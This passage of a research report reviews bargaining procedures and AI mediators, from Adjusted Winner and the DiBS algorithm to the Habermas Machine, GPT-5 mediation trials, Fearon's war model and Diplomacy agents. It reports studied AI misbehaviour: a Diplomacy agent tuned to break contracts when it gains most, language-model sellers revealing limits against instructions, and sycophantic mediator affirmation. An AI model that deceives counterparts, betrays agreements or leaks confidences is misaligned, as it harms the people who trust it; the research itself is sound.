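If both parties report honestly, the result is Pareto efficient, gives them equal points and splits at most one item. It is also *envy-free*, meaning neither would rather have the other's share. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) proves that no other procedure that splits at most one item is always both efficient and equal. It also shows that Adjusted Winner gives the worse-off party as many points as possible. If both parties would get nothing without an agreement, the result is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, since each one's maximum is 100 points.

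The procedure doesn't collect information about the parties' fallbacks, so it can propose an agreement that one of them would reject. For example, Ana would reject 65.6 points if she expected a court to award her the equivalent of 70.

NYU's *Adjusted Winner*, a website based on Brams and Taylor's books, applies the method to ten issues in the Panama Canal talks of 1974, using points from a book by Raiffa. The United States and Panama would each have received 66 points. Aziz and colleagues cite research that found the Camp David agreement between Egypt and Israel very close to what the procedure would have chosen. But the leaders didn't fill in point sheets, so the comparison depends on points that researchers assigned to them.

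Points also work badly when the value of one issue depends on another. NYU warns that the parties may have to bargain hard over what the issues are, and what winning each one means, before they can assign points. Points can undervalue sharing, too. In *Some Results on Adjusted Winner*, Pacuit, Parikh and Salame give the example of two people who both want a car only at weekends, and who need it at the same time on half of them. If they take turns on those weekends, each can use the car 75% of the times they want it, but the procedure would count half a car as 50 points.

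### What happens when a party knows the other's points

Suppose Ana learns Ben's points. She can claim to value the workshop and the stock only slightly more than he does by reporting 32 for the workshop, 21 for the stock and 47 for the laser cutter. She still wins the first two, but they seem to be worth only 53 points to her. Ben has 50, so she gives up just 7% of the stock. She ends up with 83.2 points by her real values, and Ben gets 51.5 by his.

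Ben can do the same to Ana if he knows her points, for example by reporting 58, 26 and 16. The table gives the results in real points.

| | Ben is honest | Ben misreports |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is honest | Ana 65.6, Ben 65.6 | Ana 50.8, Ben 74.6 |
| Ana misreports | Ana 83.2, Ben 51.5 | Ana 34.7, Ben 34.3 |

If both misreport, Ana gets the laser cutter and Ben gets the workshop, the opposite of what they want. An honest party gets at least 50 points whatever the other does, so Pacuit and colleagues call honesty the only safe policy, although misreporting can sometimes earn a party more points.

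According to NYU's site, manipulation is not a practical problem because a party rarely knows the other's points precisely enough. But divorcing spouses can often estimate each other's points quite well, according to the same site, and a company that has settled hundreds of similar claims might be able to as well. Aziz and colleagues found that, with a suitable rule for breaking ties, an equilibrium always exists, is efficient by the parties' real values, and gives them at least three quarters of the total points that honest reports would have produced. This is some reassurance, but the parties would still have to find that equilibrium, and Ana and Ben do not find it in the bottom right of the table.

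### Learning what people want

Few people can say offhand that a workshop is worth 60 points out of 100 to them. NYU suggests ranking the issues first, then comparing each with the next one on the list. If the first issue matters twice as much as the second, and the second one and a half times as much as the third, the points are about 55, 27 and 18. The person can check them by asking whether different bundles worth 50 points really feel like half of the total value.

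When issues interact, it becomes impractical for the parties to describe all their preferences in advance. With 20 yes-or-no issues, there are more than a million possible packages, too many to rate. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes a mediator that instead asks about particular packages as it searches.

People usually find it easier to compare options than to rate them. Someone who can't put a number on either of two schedules may know at once which one they prefer. Comparisons also avoid the problem that some people rate strictly and others generously, because "I prefer the second" means the same thing from both. But comparisons don't show how strongly someone prefers one option to the other.

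A language model could instead infer preferences from a conversation and then answer the tool's questions for the person. Its guesses may be poor, as they often were in Anthropic's book exchange. A tool that relied on such answers without checking them could propose a deal that would be efficient only if the guesses were right.

### A mediator that sees only directions

Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, designed a mediation algorithm that uses only each party's favourite agreement and, for any draft, the direction in which that party would most like to change it. The algorithm needs no measure of how much anyone values anything.

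Suppose Ana and Ben share a workshop and have to choose its temperature. Ana's favourite is 17°C, Ben's is 23°C, and the first draft is 18°C. Ana asks for a lower temperature and Ben asks for a higher one. If the mediator gave both requests equal weight, they would cancel out and the draft would stay at 18°C. The improving direction method would also stop there, because no change helps both.

Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, called DiBS, gives more weight to whoever is further from their favourite:

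1. Find each party's favourite agreement.
2. Ask each party for its preferred direction of change from the current draft, and represent it as an arrow of length 1.
3. Multiply each arrow by the distance between the draft and that party's favourite, and add the results.
4. Move the draft a small step in the combined direction, and repeat with smaller and smaller steps.

The next draft is *x* + α Σ *r*ᵢ*g*ᵢ, where *x* is the current draft, α is the step size, *r*ᵢ is party *i*'s distance from its favourite and *g*ᵢ is its arrow. A draft of 18°C is 5 degrees below Ben's favourite and 1 degree above Ana's, so the combined pull is 4 degrees upwards. With a step size of 0.1, the next draft is 18.4°C. Later drafts approach 20°C, where the two pulls cancel.

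The mediator can propose small changes to the current draft instead of asking for arrows directly. Each party says whether it prefers the changed version by answering "yes", "no" or "indifferent". Existing algorithms can estimate the direction of each party's arrow from enough such answers, even if some are mistaken.

Gupta and colleagues prove that the drafts approach a balance point from any starting draft if three conditions hold. First, any mixture of two possible agreements must also be possible. Second, each party's dissatisfaction must rise faster and faster as the draft moves away from a single favourite (*strong convexity*). Third, the slope of that dissatisfaction must not change too abruptly (*smoothness*). Under these conditions, the balance point is Pareto efficient. The algorithm also treats the parties symmetrically, and it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives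 if there is only one balance point.

These conditions fit negotiations over a temperature or an investment mix better than a dispute over who gets the house. The algorithm worked in one simulation that violated the convexity condition, in which ten agents chose positions on a plane, but the proof doesn't cover non-convex cases.

No mediator with only this information can always find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose Ana and Ben's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their favourite temperatures, and each would be as dissatisfied with no deal as with the other's favourite. Both solutions are then 20°C. If Ana's dissatisfaction grew with the fourth power instead, the Nash solution would move to about 20.6°C and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 20.7°C. In both cases, Ana would say "colder" and Ben "warmer" at every temperature between 17°C and 23°C,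 so the mediator couldn't tell the cases apart.

Gupta and colleagues present it as a strength that the tool ignores how much each person suffers, because Ana can't gain by exaggerating. But the tool would also choose 20°C even if that temperature were mildly annoying for Ana and made Ben ill. And Ben can still gain by lying about his favourite temperature. If he claims that it is 29°C and answers every question accordingly, the drafts will settle at 23°C, his real favourite.

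Another weakness is that the result can depend on how distance is measured. When an agreement combines a price and a delivery date, for example, someone has to decide how many dollars count as one day. The update rule also doesn't account for what the parties would get without a deal, so a tool would have to check at the end that the agreement leaves nobody worse off than no deal would.

Gupta and colleagues tested the version based on comparisons with ten simulated investors who shared a fund of 5 to 50 stocks. They varied the number of questions per investor at each step from 1 to 10,000. Asking more questions brought the result closer to the one from exact directions, and larger portfolios required more questions. Even with very few questions, the median result was closer to the one from exact directions than the starting portfolio was. A program can answer 1,000 questions at every step,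 but a person would give up, so using the method with people probably depends on software that can predict their answers.

### What to aim at and what to disclose

The designer has to choose which agreement the tool looks for, and the choice matters even when everyone's points are known. For Ana and Ben's business, three rules that use the same points give Ben different amounts of the stock.

| Aim | Stock that goes to Ben | Points (Ana, Ben) |
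|---|---|---|
| Equal points (Adjusted Winner) | 78% | 65.6, 65.6 |
| Largest product of points (Nash) | 45% | 73.8, 59.0 |
| Largest total of points | 0% | 85, 50 |

All three are efficient, so a tool that calls its proposal "optimal" without naming its aim hides the part of the decision that Ana and Ben are most likely to disagree about. The aim is even less obvious if the developer rewards the tool for signed agreements, since the easiest way to get one may be to press whichever party gives in more readily.

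Parties who know the tool's rule can exploit it, as Ben could with his false favourite temperature. Keeping the aim secret is weak protection against this, because a company that uses the tool every week can work out the rule from its proposals. Secrecy would then favour the company over someone who uses the tool once, such as a person going through a divorce. It also isn't needed for the kind of filtering that Hörner and colleagues describe, in which both countries know the mediator's rule and only their reports to the mediator are private.

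This suggests that a tool should publish its rule and keep the parties' answers confidential. Confidentiality makes it safer to be honest, and it stops a party from manipulating Adjusted Winner in ways that require knowing the other side's points. The proposal itself can still reveal answers, as when the price proposed by Cognizant's arbiter revealed the seller's minimum. A tool that offers a party several proposals reveals more each time, so it may need to limit how many it makes or deliberately vary them.

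Confidentiality also makes the mediator harder to check. A tool that knows both limits for the desk could falsely tell the buyer that the seller won't go below $95, and the buyer would have no way to find out. Hörner and colleagues note that the World Trade Organization requires full transparency of all communications between disputants, which rules out private reports. A compromise would be to keep a complete record that only an independent auditor can read.

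Adjusted Winner's rule is easy to publish because it fits on a page. If a language model writes the proposals, there may be no explicit rule to publish. Its developer could instead run the model on many disputes with known payoffs and report how it divides the gains, including whether the division changes when one side writes more fluently or complains more.

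## Do AI mediators help people reach agreement?

People use the word "mediation" for two different tasks. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about how warm to keep their shared workshop. A mediator could write a statement that both of them endorse, such as "The workshop should be warm enough for both of us to work well". Or it could help them settle on 20°C, which requires each of them to give something up. They can agree on the statement without getting any closer to agreeing on a temperature, because endorsing the statement doesn't require either of them to compromise.

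The best-known evidence for AI mediators comes from writing statements. The evidence about settling disputes is newer and much weaker.

### Writing a statement for a group

The *Habermas Machine*, built at Google DeepMind, takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, made it from two specially trained versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Groups of about five people use it to discuss a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

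1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements.
3. The other model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings. It produces a few winning statements this way, and the group votes on them for real.
5. Each person privately criticises the group's choice. The system drafts revised statements by the same method, and the group votes again.

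Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election did more than any other component to produce statements people endorsed. An earlier system predicted how strongly each person would agree with a statement, then either added up the scores or used only the lowest one. Rankings avoid two problems with that approach. It required comparing one person's strength of feeling with another's, which caused the trouble with Ana and Ben's schedule ratings, and it could reward people who exaggerated.

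However, rankings also don't show how much a minority dislikes the winner. If three people in a group of five put the same draft first, it wins whatever the other two think. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) considers a stricter standard, the *proportional veto core*, which lets each subgroup block a share of the drafts proportional to its size. With five people and 32 drafts, any two people could block a draft that both ranked below at least 20 of the others. The machine could meet this standard with a different voting rule.

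### How much did it help?

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They trained one randomly chosen member of each group to write group statements and offered that person a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, though not significantly fairer as summaries of the opinions.

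The human mediators were not professionals and could not revise their statements after criticism, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine compares with an expert. The machine was clearly faster, writing statements in seconds while people needed several minutes.

In other groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have done so only because they had just put effort into criticising the original. To check, the researchers had 50 more groups rank revised statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which was given the criticisms. The groups ranked the statements written with the criticisms higher.

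People's own views also moved closer together. The researchers measured *group agreement* as the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, so a group of five split four to one scores 60. After the discussions, this score was about 8 points higher on average, equivalent to one person switching to the majority side in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

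Reading other people's opinions without a mediator did not bring views closer together in 75 further groups. When a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, the group's views moved together about as much as when the machine's statement won. This suggests that the benefit comes from the procedure, in which a mediator hears everyone privately and then offers a common text, rather than from the machine.

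These experiments involved 5,734 British adults. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) calls them a representative sample, but most were volunteers from a website that recruits people for research. Only the 200 people in an online citizens' assembly, held in April and May 2023, were chosen to match the UK population. They discussed nine issues over three weekly sessions, and their agreement rose too. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%, though views on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine does not check facts, so a group that starts with false beliefs may end up agreeing on them.

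### What does an endorsement show?

Critics have mostly accepted these numbers but questioned what they mean. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that people may endorse a statement either because they have reasoned their way to common ground or because a language model has found wording vague enough for everyone to accept. Since endorsement looks the same in both cases, the paper suggests also measuring how well participants integrate each other's perspectives.

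Participants rated their own positions on issues like asylum and prisons separately from the statements, and those positions changed. This partly answers the concern that people agreed only because the statements were vague, since vague wording alone would not have changed their views. But a well-written text can persuade people who haven't thought about the other side's reasons, and the experiments don't rule that out.

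Others object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought discussion should be steered towards consensus, and Palomo Hernández's argument that the machine's training and voting rule build in a particular view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post on the Communications of the ACM website, calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate.

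Tessler, Bakker and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They say that a group statement can record a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process without agreeing with all of it. This makes the machine less likely to suppress disagreement, but it also makes an endorsement weaker evidence that the group could agree on a decision. For example, Ana and Ben could both endorse an accurate account of why they disagree about the temperature.

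The people who take part may not be typical either. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, especially if they already distrusted AI. The resulting statement may therefore reflect common ground only among people who don't mind AI facilitation.

Even willing participants have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This removes most of that work, but also much of the protection people get from criticising a draft themselves. In Anthropic's book exchange, agents that had chatted with someone for five minutes often got that person's preferences wrong, and political opinions are probably no easier to learn.

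### Do minority views survive?

The Habermas Machine represented minority views well in small groups. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues used a text-analysis model to place opinions and statements on a scale between the two sides of each issue. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the statements revised after criticism.

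Although dissenters got more than their share of the text, more people moved towards the majority than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

Results for large groups are less encouraging. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each question and asked people whether they thought their view was in the minority. Every language model that summarised the opinions represented the minority views less well than the other views.

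These findings are compatible. One dissenter in a group of five supplies a fifth of the opinions and can object to the draft, while someone whose opinion is one of 1,000 in a summary has neither advantage. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues suggest that their method could work for hundreds of people, but they tested it only on groups of up to five. An organiser using it for a whole city can't assume that minorities will keep their extra weight.

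### Good messages don't guarantee good outcomes

In a dispute, a mediator has to help people accept terms that at least one of them dislikes. Some of the most optimistic results on whether AI can do this come from studies without any disputants. For *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) wrote 50 short disputes of four messages each, such as a quarrel over a noisy dog. Human annotators and GPT-4o each chose how to intervene, for example by calming people down or proposing a solution, and then wrote a message to the two sides. Evaluators compared the results without knowing who had written them.

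Evaluators judged GPT-4o's choice of intervention to be at least as good as the human's in 62% of cases. The two were nearly even, with GPT-4o's choice judged better in 22 cases, the human's better in 19, and 9 ties. GPT-4o did better at writing messages. Evaluators rated its messages at least as good as the human's in 84% of cases, and better in 60%.

None of the annotators or evaluators had experience as mediators, and the annotators were among the paper's authors. The annotators sometimes misunderstood the dispute or took a side. One told a person who had posted an embarrassing picture, "you must delete the picture". GPT-4o's messages were smoother and more neutral, but nobody replied to them, so the study can't show whether they would have helped.

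In *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, Hale, Kim and colleagues tested a GPT model on recorded disputes. The model chose to intervene more often when frustration was high or when the talks later failed. This suggests that it could recognise when people needed help, but because the disputes were already over, it again had no effect on what they did.

In *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the mediator's messages affect what happens next, although the parties are simulated. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the negotiators in six cases from Harvard teaching materials, such as a drug company and a health insurer negotiating a contract. *ProMediate* compared negotiations with no mediator, a simple mediator, and a "socially intelligent" mediator that first diagnosed what was going wrong and then chose a strategy. Both mediators ran on GPT-4.1, which also scored how far the parties agreed.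 The table shows how much this score rose over the conversation, in percentage points, with each figure averaged over 30 conversations.

| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Simple mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to accommodate each other | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 |
| No particular style | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 |
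| Competing | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 |

The socially intelligent mediator helped proportionally most when the parties were competing. Parties who preferred to deal with easy topics first made more progress without any mediator. Perhaps the mediator kept bringing up the topics they were avoiding, although that could be useful in a longer negotiation. A mediator therefore needs to know when to stay quiet. Tan and colleagues did not test this because their mediator always had to speak.

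ProMediate also gives a reason to doubt studies that judge mediators only by their messages. GPT-4.1 rated how well each intervention addressed the problems in the conversation, and these ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with how agreement changed afterwards. Liu and colleagues suggest that stubborn parties may reject good suggestions, and that a good mediator may have to bring a hidden disagreement into the open, which makes agreement look lower for a while.

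A simulated dispute can sound realistic and still misrepresent how often angry people refuse a reasonable offer. Twelve student volunteers found the ProMediate conversations natural, and *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) recruited legal experts to check its simulated legal disputes, but such checks may not reveal this error.

### Testing mediators on people

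In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people each play a seller in a dispute with a customer, and measured how it ended. The customer had bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew. The customer said the wrong jersey had arrived, the seller said the customer had misread the listing, and both had posted bad reviews. They had to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies. GPT-4o always played the customer because the researchers wanted disputes angry enough to need a mediator. The sellers learned only afterwards that the customer was an AI.

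Before starting, each seller divided 100 points among the issues by importance. The buyer always gave 57 points to the refund and 14 to keeping their own review. The average seller gave 39 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to getting the buyer's review removed. The seller can therefore concede on the refund in return for the buyer conceding on the review, the same kind of trade as with the desk's price and delivery date.

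Some disputes had no mediator, some had an untrained person recruited online, and some had GPT-5, with a smaller model controlling when GPT-5 intervened.

| Mediator | Disputes | Settled | Ended in a walkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 | 29 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 27 | 54.2% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 21 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. Compared with no mediator, GPT-5's plausible effect ranges from preventing 25 walkouts per 100 disputes to causing 11 more. If it prevents about 7 per 100, a study would need roughly 800 disputes in each condition to detect the effect reliably.

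GPT-5 seemed to do better at calming people down. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 before its messages to 0.18 after them, but did not fall significantly with human mediators or without a mediator. However, GPT-4.1 scored the emotions, and its scores matched human ratings only moderately for anger and hardly at all for sadness and fear. When Hale and Gratch analysed anger separately, the difference between the conditions was not quite significant.

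GPT-5 also suggested trades much more often, at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides' priorities differed most, they earned more points in total with GPT-5 than with a human mediator, but this result also narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Hale and Gratch did not make the same comparison with unmediated disputes, so the experiment does not show whether GPT-5 found better deals than the parties would have found alone.

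Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its points. A real mediator has to find this out by asking, and people have reasons to exaggerate. GPT-5's task was therefore much easier than it would be in practice.

In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) studied how well a mediator can learn what people want. Their system, built on GPT-4o, prepares one person at a time for a negotiation, a step that mediators often skip to save time and money. In their first study, 38 students imagined a quarrel with roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to the AI for about ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups. The AI estimated the students' preferences with 36% less error than the professionals did.

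The roommates were fictional, so there was no negotiation outcome to measure. On a five-point scale, the students rated the disputed issues 0.36 points less important than before after talking to a human mediator, but 0.20 points more important after talking to the AI. The AI had affirmed what they said in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the human rate. A mediator that keeps telling both sides their demands are reasonable could make them less willing to compromise when they negotiate. Bergen and Kraus later rewrote the instructions, which cut the AI's rate of affirmation to 16.8%, slightly below the human rate.

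### Mediators already in use

Since the 1990s, companies and public bodies have offered *online dispute resolution*, which uses the internet to help people settle disputes. One early service, SquareTrade, handled disputes between eBay buyers and sellers. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri v2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) says adoption of such services has been lukewarm.

Adri is an AI mediator for common two-party disputes over small sums, which seldom reach a human mediator. According to Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion*, it first interviews each side privately about what happened, which documents matter and what a resolution would look like, then looks for common ground. It does not analyse the law or predict what a court would decide, so people get no estimate of their disagreement point, and someone with a strong legal case could accept much less than a court would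 award. This description comes from the company's founder, and there seems to be no independent study of Adri's settlements.

Older tools use fixed rules instead of language models. Bailey (2019), in *Robot Mediator Settles Court Case for the First Time*, reports that the program Smartsettle ONE settled a three-month dispute over unpaid counselling fees after earlier mediation had failed. Both sides made private offers, and the program rewarded whoever moved quickly towards the range where a settlement was possible. The reward gives people a reason not to hold out, but it can't remove the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved. We also can't tell from one case whether the two sides would have settled anyway before their court hearing.

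A language model can also assist a human mediator instead of replacing one. *LLMediator* (2023), by Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, describes a prototype in which GPT-4 rewords hostile messages and either suggests what a mediator might say or writes to the parties directly. If a human checks each suggestion before sending it, mistakes are less likely to reach the parties.

Mediation run by AI is not yet the norm, according to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation*. There appears to be no completed randomised trial of a language-model mediator with real disputants. The closest is *An experiment on algorithmic mediation*, a trial registered by researchers at York University and the University of Sydney, but its mediator follows fixed rules and the trial is due to run until March 2027.

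### What could go wrong?

Growing evidence that ordinary mediation can disadvantage less powerful people, particularly those marginalised by gender, race or ethnicity, prompted the trial. An AI mediator could therefore be an improvement without being perfectly neutral, but researchers have hardly measured whether it is one. In the jersey dispute, when priorities differed, GPT-5's advantage over human mediators was statistically significant for sellers' points but not for buyers'. The two estimates were close, so this is not good evidence that GPT-5 favoured sellers.

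A complaint from one side wouldn't prove that an AI mediator is biased. *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) points out that any decision an AI agent makes in a mediation will go against what at least one person wants. A better test would be to run the same dispute twice, swapping only the two sides' names or writing styles. If the terms changed, the mediator would be responding to names or writing styles, which should not matter.

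A mediator whose success depends on agreement may pressure people to agree. Hale and Gratch paid their human mediators a bonus only if the parties settled, and DeepMind trained the Habermas Machine to maximise endorsement. This does little harm when the goal is a group statement, but in a sale it can cost someone money. If a dealer has offered $90 for the desk and the buyer will pay only $85, a mediator that talks the seller into accepting $85 improves its settlement rate but costs the seller $5. Almost half of the disputes GPT-5 mediated still ended with one side walking out, so it did not force people to settle. However, it often proposed specific terms, and the settlement rate doesn't show whether some of those who accepted felt pushed.

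None of these experiments measured how often an AI mediator reveals something one side told it in confidence. There is some reason to worry, because some of the language-model sellers in Shah and colleagues' house sale revealed their limits against instructions. In the jersey dispute, one of the AI mediator's messages listed what each side wanted before suggesting a compromise. That is helpful when both sides have already stated their wants in front of each other. After private interviews like Adri's, a business could learn from such a message the least its customer would accept.

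No one has followed people long enough to learn whether they regret their settlements. The experiments with people all collected their answers soon after the conversation. Hale and Gratch asked the sellers to divide their 100 points again after the dispute, and the new order of priorities matched the old one only moderately (average rank correlation 0.58). Some sellers may have discovered what they cared about by arguing over it, or may have talked themselves into valuing what they got. In either case, a settlement designed around what people say at the start can fit them less well by the end of the session. To find out about lasting regret, researchers would have to contact people months after real disputes, including some who had refused to settle.

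## Can AI systems negotiate or mediate between states?

If the seller in the jersey dispute agrees to a refund and then keeps the money, the customer can go to court. A state that signs a border treaty and later moves its army across the line may suffer for it, but no court can make it withdraw.

A state also consists of several principals. A foreign minister may want a treaty that the army opposes and parliament will vote down. And the balance of power can shift after the signing, so in ten years one state may think the terms both accepted this year give the other far too much.

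### Why states fight when they could settle

Fearon (1995) asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why two rational states would ever fight. War destroys lives and resources, so both states would gain by agreeing beforehand to the settlement that fighting would produce.

Suppose states A and B both claim a territory worth 1. A would win a war over it with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost A 0.10 and B 0.15. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50 to A and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B. A prefers any share above 0.50 to war, and B prefers any division that gives A less than 0.75. In general, both prefer peace when A's share lies between *p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*_A and *c*_B are the costs. The range is as wide as the two costs combined, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a settlement.

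War is the disagreement point here. If utility is proportional to territory, Nash's solution gives A 0.625 of the territory, because A is more likely to win and would lose less by fighting. A mediation tool that used Nash's rule would therefore propose a treaty that reflects each side's military strength.

States can miss this range because they hide what they know. If A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 65%, A will insist on at least 0.70 and B on at least 0.50, which add up to more than the whole. Talking may not correct such mistakes, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But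 Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it. Unlike a desk seller, who can prove their limit without changing the desk, a state may become weaker by proving its strength.

Fearon distinguishes between secrets that governments keep from each other and honest disagreements among analysts who have the same facts but find war too complicated to predict. AI might help with the disagreements, for example if both governments ran the same forecasting model on the same public data, but it couldn't have revealed what Japan was hiding from Russia.

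States that agree on their odds of winning a war may still be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose the territory yields equal income for ten years, and A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 now to 0.95 next year. By fighting now, B can expect 0.25 of the total income after subtracting its losses from the war. If B waits, A can demand everything from next year on, since B would then expect to lose more from a war than it gained. Even if A gives B all of the first year's income, B gets only 0.10 of the total, so it fights now. Both would prefer a permanent 60–40 split, but A cannot bind its future government to respect it. Programs that read each other's code don't solve this, because A's future government could switch off a program that forbids it to attack.

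An advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. If A would win with probability 0.75 by attacking first but only 0.45 if B attacked first, A would need a share of at least 0.65 to leave B alone, and B would attack unless A's share was less than 0.60, so no division would satisfy both. Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself, because he finds no leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914. He thinks it more often narrows the range of acceptable deals and makes other problems harder to solve.

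Some prizes also seem impossible to divide, such as the Spanish throne in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War. The states could avoid the cost of fighting by holding a lottery that gave A the throne with probability 0.6. But if A lost the lottery, it would rather fight for an expected payoff of 0.50 than accept nothing. This supports Powell's (2006) argument that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems.

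Fearon's model treats each state as one actor, although he considers domestic politics very important in practice. Suppose A's leader would bear none of the cost of war and would gain prestige worth 0.20 from it. The leader would refuse anything below 0.80, which is more than B would ever concede, even though A's citizens would be better off with 0.60 than with war. An AI delegate that served this leader faithfully would refuse the same offers and so help start the war.

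### Promises that players can break

The board game Diplomacy lets researchers test negotiation when agreements aren't enforced. Seven players control armies and fleets on a map of Europe. They can promise each other anything before a turn, then all move at once, and no rule makes them keep their word.

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) took programs that could play Diplomacy but not communicate, and let pairs of them make contracts for the next turn. Some programs could only agree not to attack each other, while others could agree on exact moves. To choose exact moves, a program sampled possible contracts and simulated what might follow. It then applied Nash's bargaining solution, with each player's chance of winning as its utility and the outcome without a contract as the disagreement point.

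When contracts were binding, programs that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones if they agreed on exact moves, and up to 1.56 times as often if they used peace contracts. Programs added later, which signed contracts but broke them when that looked profitable, won two to three times as often as the honest negotiators.

Honest programs could defend themselves by refusing to deal with a cheat for the rest of the game. Punishing the cheat was a stronger defence. Programs did this by choosing moves that raised their own chance of winning and lowered the cheat's. When most players punished cheats this way, habitual cheats won less often than other players.

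Kramár and colleagues then tuned an agent to choose when to cheat against six opponents that punished cheating. It waited until it had a lot to gain and the others were too weak to retaliate.

| | Peace contracts | Contracts for exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the tuned cheat kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
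| Extra wins compared with a punishing opponent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Punishment therefore made the cheat keep 99.8% of its agreements. But that record is little help in predicting whether it will keep the most important one. The cheat won 53% of the games in which it betrayed someone, partly because it had waited for the others to weaken. Fearon makes the same point about two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace. The threat of future punishment doesn't protect either of them if the first betrayal is fatal.

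Cheating is also harder to detect between states than between these programs, because everyone can see each move on a Diplomacy board, whereas a state may hide a weapons programme for years. Punishing a cheater can also hurt the punisher, and Kramár and colleagues found that their population of honest programs was only close to stable, because programs that kept learning might stop punishing or begin to cheat.

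These programs exchanged formal contracts, but Cicero, which Meta announced in 2022, negotiated in ordinary language by combining a dialogue module with one for strategic reasoning. It played Diplomacy at a human level, according to *AI Moral Enhancement*. Later work suggests that a language model's readiness to cooperate depends on which company made it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) describes a 2025 study he wrote with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating, with disastrous results for them among hostile players.

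### Simulated climate talks

Climate negotiations lack an enforcer too, and they involve many more parties. Each country pays for its own emissions cuts, while all share the benefit. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduces RICE-N, a simulation for comparing rules for such talks. It adds negotiation, trade and tariffs to RICE, an established model of regional economies and the climate. Each region is a program that learns by trial and error to increase its own population's long-run consumption. Every five simulated years, the regions negotiate and then decide how much to save, trade and cut emissions.

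Under the bilateral protocol, each region proposes a pair of minimum cuts to every other region, one for itself and one for the other. If one of a region's agreements requires a 20% cut and another requires 35%, the region has to cut at least 35%. Over 100 runs, the simulated world warmed less on average with these talks than without them.

However, once a region had agreed to a cut, the software removed all smaller cuts from its options. Regions could refuse an agreement but not break one, so the result shows what talks might achieve if someone could enforce the agreements. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic than letting regions see violations and learn to punish them.

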